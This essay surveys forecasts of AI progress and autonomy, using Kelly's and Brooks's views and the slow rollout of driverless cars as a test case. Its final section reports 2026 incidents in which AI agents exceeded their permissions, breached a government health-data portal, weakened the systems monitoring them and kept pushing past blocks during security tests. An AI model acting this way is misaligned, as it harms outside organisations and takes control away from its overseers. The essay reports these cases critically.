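Noah Smith is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion and doubts that it matters much. On Noahpinion, he argues that at the present rate AI will become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years, and that robotics will probably follow. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

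The economic effects might also be uneven. Smith observes that businesses tend to adopt a technology once it passes some threshold of usefulness, and that it then raises productivity in a short burst. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found this pattern. Steady progress in AI could cross many such thresholds, one industry at a time, and each industry would go through what Smith calls a little local Singularity.

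If r is slightly below 1, progress never runs away, but AI can still pass human ability in one field after another, which is a serious problem for anyone who finds Naam's conclusion reassuring. The absence of a runaway mainly gives people more time to prepare. Smith thinks even this benefit is easy to exaggerate, since halving the pace of progress would only move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But five extra years would be a long time for safety researchers, and for governments that are only now writing their first AI laws.

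Smith assumes that the steady progress will continue, but Naam's argument gives some reason to doubt that. If every step takes far more compute and money than the last, progress will slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending. Naam reports that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to keeping up the current pace. AI's work on its own successors could therefore carry it to vastly superhuman ability, even if the loop is never strong enough to run away.

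## Autonomy without a Singularity: Kelly, Brooks and driverless cars

Others before Naam expected machines to improve themselves without runaway progress. Kevin Kelly, a writer at *Wired* magazine, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, held similar views in the 2000s. Kelly based his on the shape of growth curves and the slowness of experiments, and Brooks drew on decades of building robots. In 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates so that anyone could check them. Driverless cars are a good test of both views, because engineers have worked on them for about forty years.

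### A Singularity that is always near

Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a February 2006 essay on the blog The Technium, that a Singularity seems close from every point on an exponential. Suppose a quantity doubles every three years and someone plots its last thirty years on ordinary axes. It has grown about a thousandfold, with half of that growth in the last three years, so the line is almost flat until it rises steeply at the right-hand edge. A chart drawn a century earlier would have looked the same. One of Kurzweil's milestone charts stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line, it implied that the Singularity was due immediately. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 with the same result.

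Kelly is right that on an exponential curve the singularity always appears a little way ahead. But a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, so forecasts based on the 1960 population curve converge on the same date as time passes.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that "Singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outsider can hardly see any further. This reading doesn't require anything to become infinite, but it doesn't explain why the horizon should be in 2045, because if people can only ever see a few decades ahead, the horizon moves with them.

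Kelly also questioned whether people are clever enough to start the loop that Good described. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't build a mind smarter than its own. A smarter mind would keep the loop going only if it could build one smarter still. Nobody had much evidence on this in 2006. METR's measurements at Anthropic now suggest that people and AI together can build AI that is better at AI research, but the measurements don't show that AI could continue the loop without people.

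### Thinking can't replace experiments

Kelly accepted that a smarter-than-human AI might well exist before 2045. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he imagined one appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that not much would happen the next day. Believers in the Singularity expected such a machine to work out protein folding within hours and have the parts for nanotechnology delivered within days. Kelly called this "thinkism," the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on cells take months or years to produce results, and physicists need a collider however clever they are.

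If a new treatment takes two years of thought and eight years of trials, instant thought shortens the work from ten years to eight. A better thinker might also need fewer trials, which would shorten the work further, but some trials would remain.

Research on proteins has since partly tested Kelly's argument. In 2020, 25 years before the birthday Kelly imagined, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of natural proteins. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. In mathematics, which needs no laboratory, AI advanced far faster in 2026 than Kelly's essay would suggest.

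AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on chips and can finish in hours or weeks, so the argument is much stronger against an overnight cure for ageing than against an explosion in software. For software, the argument amounts to the dispute about compute for experiments.

In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) wrote that a cheap synthetic mind able to learn and improve itself would disrupt human life hundreds of times more than electricity had. But he expected people to start using it gradually, often for silly purposes.

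### Kelly's test for autonomy

Kelly applied the idea of autonomy to technology as a whole, which he calls the "technium." In *humans are the sex organs of technology*, Kelly (2008) argued that a system can have an agenda even if it depends on another system to survive. The human mind depends on a body that has to eat and breathe, and Kelly thought technology could similarly depend on people while following tendencies of its own.

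That is hard to test, but in *What Technology Wants* Kelly also offered a checklist for individual systems. He suggested calling a system autonomous if it shows any of these traits: self-repair, self-defense, self-maintenance, control of its own goals, or self-improvement. He knew of no technological system with all of them, though many had some. Communication networks could repair themselves. Drones couldn't, though they could steer themselves and stay in the air for hours.

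A single trait is an easy requirement to meet, and the checklist mostly measures how well a machine can look after itself. A driverless taxi does badly on it because passengers choose where the taxi goes, and people clean, charge and repair it. Yet the taxi can carry a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel. A machine can therefore do a great deal on its own without being anything like an independent organism.

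### Brooks's gradual machines

In a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Brooks described the Singularity as "a period, not an event," according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. In the 2008 essay *I Am a Robot*, he expected machines to grow more intelligent with each generation under ordinary economic pressures. He strongly suspected that human-like AI would not arrive before 2030. Such AI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred.

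These abilities have advanced separately. Language models write far better than any four-year-old, while Brooks still expects robot hands to be "pathetic" compared with human ones after 2036. In the same essay, he reassured readers that people would stay ahead of their machines by building the same technology into their own bodies, but very few people have done so.

Brooks (2017) thought human-level AI was possible in principle but much further away than most forecasters believed. Part of his evidence was that biologists had known the full wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway there. He added that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

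The worm example turned out to matter little, since language models didn't need a simulated brain. Code was a better test, and machines passed it within a few years. AI agents now finish programming tasks that take a professional about a week. Brooks described the machines of 2017 correctly, but their weakness was a poor guide to progress over the next nine years.

His warning about extrapolation has held up better. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) describes how storage on mobile phones grew exponentially until a typical user could fit in all their music and photos, then grew much more slowly. Growth slowed because people had enough storage, not because engineers had reached a physical limit. Similarly, families stopped wanting more children long before the food ran out.

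### Forty years of driverless cars

Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car in 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns showed one on a freeway outside Munich. The idea attracted wide interest only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a series of races. In the Mojave Desert in 2004, the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. The following year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six teams finished a mock city course where they had to obey traffic rules.

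The distance driverless cars covered in the desert grew about eighteenfold in nineteen months. Extrapolating from that would have put driverless taxis only a few years away, and executives did promise them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, tracks twenty dates that company leaders gave around 2017. He reports that eighteen of those dates had passed and that none of the twenty promises had come true.

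Rides with no one in the driver's seat did arrive, but more slowly and in fewer places. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened them to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran a service in San Francisco until late 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service and closed it for good a year later. Authorities had also worried about robotaxis causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024).

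Waymo operated in five US cities by the end of 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026. Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that by August its license covered about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That is still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars there. Amazon's Zoox was a distant second, with small service areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin started in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat.

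### One permission at a time

Engineers call a car "level 4" if it never needs a human to take over within a set area and in suitable weather, and "level 5" if it has no such restrictions. No company says it has reached level 5. Waymo has instead added places, conditions and tasks one by one. In the Bay Area, it began in San Francisco, opened a separate area in Palo Alto, and by November 2025 had announced service across 260 square miles down to San Jose. It offered freeway trips only to customers who had signed up for them. Waymo served San Jose's airport before San Francisco's, where it at first tested with a person in the front seat.

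The range of roads where driverless cars operate can also shrink. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. The company had not said when it would serve cities with heavy snow.

The cars also depend on people whom passengers rarely see. Customer agents answer calls, and remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often remote staff step in, though Brooks says it is believed to be every few miles.

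During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. About eight people can cover that. If a blackout makes every car need that minute once every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. This would give them more autonomy, partly because human supervision had failed to keep up.

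Engineers can use recorded trips to train better driving software, so each generation of cars can help improve the next. But people run every round of this process, and no Waymo car designs its successor. Autonomy still grew through ordinary engineering, billions of dollars of investment and a long series of permissions.

### Brooks's record

When Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, he wrote that "having ideas is easy," according to ArcaMax. He thought making them real was hard, and deploying them at scale was harder still. He promised to review the list every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and some also have a latest date. The results below are independent of Brooks's own scoring.

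| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Situation in 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 | About right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too pessimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | About ten cities planned by the end of the year | Almost certainly right |
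| A city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 to 2031 | Hardly any city has considered it | Latest date in danger |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Right on timing |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that carries parcels from van to hallway | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Almost certainly right |

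Brooks does not count the 2032 prediction as a miss. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he described, eight years early, but objects that humans still assist the cars and that the cars don't always stop where passengers want. One dropped him away from his house even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. These shortcomings are real, but in July he agreed to count services with remote staff towards the prediction about 50 cities, which he expects to win either way. That looser standard is more sensible, because a remote helper who occasionally gives an instruction isn't driving the car, and by that standard he was much too pessimistic about 2032.

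The language-model entry is generous in the other direction, because language models are a form of deep learning and so a doubtful example of something beyond it. Brooks also says he had no idea the big new thing would be language models.

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because only an early arrival can prove it wrong. Predicting "not before 2500" for every entry would have produced no errors so far. Brooks's dates are more informative, since many people called them absurdly pessimistic in 2018, but they show his skill at resisting hype more than his skill at predicting when progress will come. Predicting that something will happen by a given date is harder. Besides the ban on human drivers, he expected tourists to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and both companies offering them have paused flights.

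Brooks was also wrong about how driverless cars would arrive. In the 2018 Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he expected cities to set aside areas with different laws, where the cars would not have to cope with human drivers. Instead, Waymo's cars learned to drive among human drivers on ordinary streets. Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread slowly, but he underestimated how far they could adapt to existing cities.

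### Do cars tell us anything about software?

An obvious objection to using driverless cars as a guide to AI is that software can spread much faster. Every car needs a chassis, sensors and a depot, and a mistake can kill someone. A company that doubles its fleet every year needs ten years to make it a thousand times larger, while a company with enough chips can start a thousand copies of a software agent in an afternoon.

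Brooks answers that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping the world economy takes more than 50. Programmers began Unix in 1969 and its free relative Linux in 1991, but Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Although copying the software cost nothing, adoption was slow because businesses had to rebuild their systems or preferred to see how it worked for others first.

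A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50. He replied that people in every earlier wave of hype had also thought their own time was special. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the idea, but it doesn't settle the question. AI agents can do some of the work of adopting them, such as rewriting a company's old programs, which Linux couldn't do. Agents are clearly spreading faster than driverless cars among the people who build agents, as at OpenAI, but much less evenly among ordinary firms.

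Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain this unevenness through institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones.

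The history of driverless cars supports them in part. Brooks reports that Tesla apparently could not get permits for its supervised taxis in several cities where it had promised service, and he thinks angry residents could still force robotaxis off the streets. But the technology also has limits. Waymo left the freeways because of safety incidents, and its cars still call for help. Institutions seem to matter most once a machine works well enough to be worth permitting.

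### Agents that exceeded their permissions

Institutions can set the pace only where they control what a machine may do. During 2026, several companies' AI agents took actions no one had authorized. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One agent breached an Australian government health-data portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Others treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

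In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four similar episodes in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. People had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

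The agents in these incidents needed a goal, some skill with computers, more access than anyone intended, and enough persistence to keep going when blocked. They did not need to be superhumanly intelligent or to have redesigned themselves. Most of the known harm has been limited, and companies presumably learn from each case. But a government has a serious problem if an agent has entered its records, however fast AI is improving.

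When a Waymo car can't decide what to do, it usually stops and waits for a person, which blocks the street but gives everyone time to react. In the worst of these incidents, the agents, by contrast, kept looking for another way through. Waymo also needs permission to carry passengers in a new city, while an agent with a network connection can reach another organization's computers before anyone there knows it exists.
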